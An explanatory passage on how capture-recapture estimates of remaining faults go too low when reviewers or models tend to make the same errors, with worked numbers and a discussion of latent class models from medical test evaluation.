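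The formula assumes that faults found in one search are no more likely than the rest to be found in the other. This is rarely true, because some faults are easier to spot. Suppose there are 100 faults, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer finds about 50, and about 41 are on both lists, so the formula gives an estimated total of 61. The reviewers have found 59 between them, so the team would conclude that only two remain, when 41 do.

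Using models instead of people for the two searches creates the same problem, because models' errors tend to overlap. If a team assumed that its baseline and candidate were equally accurate and made errors independently, it would calculate from 3% churn that each had an error rate of about 1.5%. In the 10,000-input example, the real rates are 10% and 9%.

Medical statisticians have tried to avoid this with *latent class models*, which treat each person's true condition as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of several tests' results. These models usually assume that the tests' errors are independent, which Hawkins and colleagues consider highly questionable. Newer models allow for correlated errors, but the analyst has to choose the form of the correlation. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues point to studies in which different choices fitted the data well but gave different estimates of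 the tests' accuracy. The FDA recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions.

When two searches tend to find the same faults, capture-recapture underestimates how many remain. A team can still use the estimate as a warning. If the estimate is 20 remaining faults, the review is not finished, but an estimate of two does not show that it is complete.
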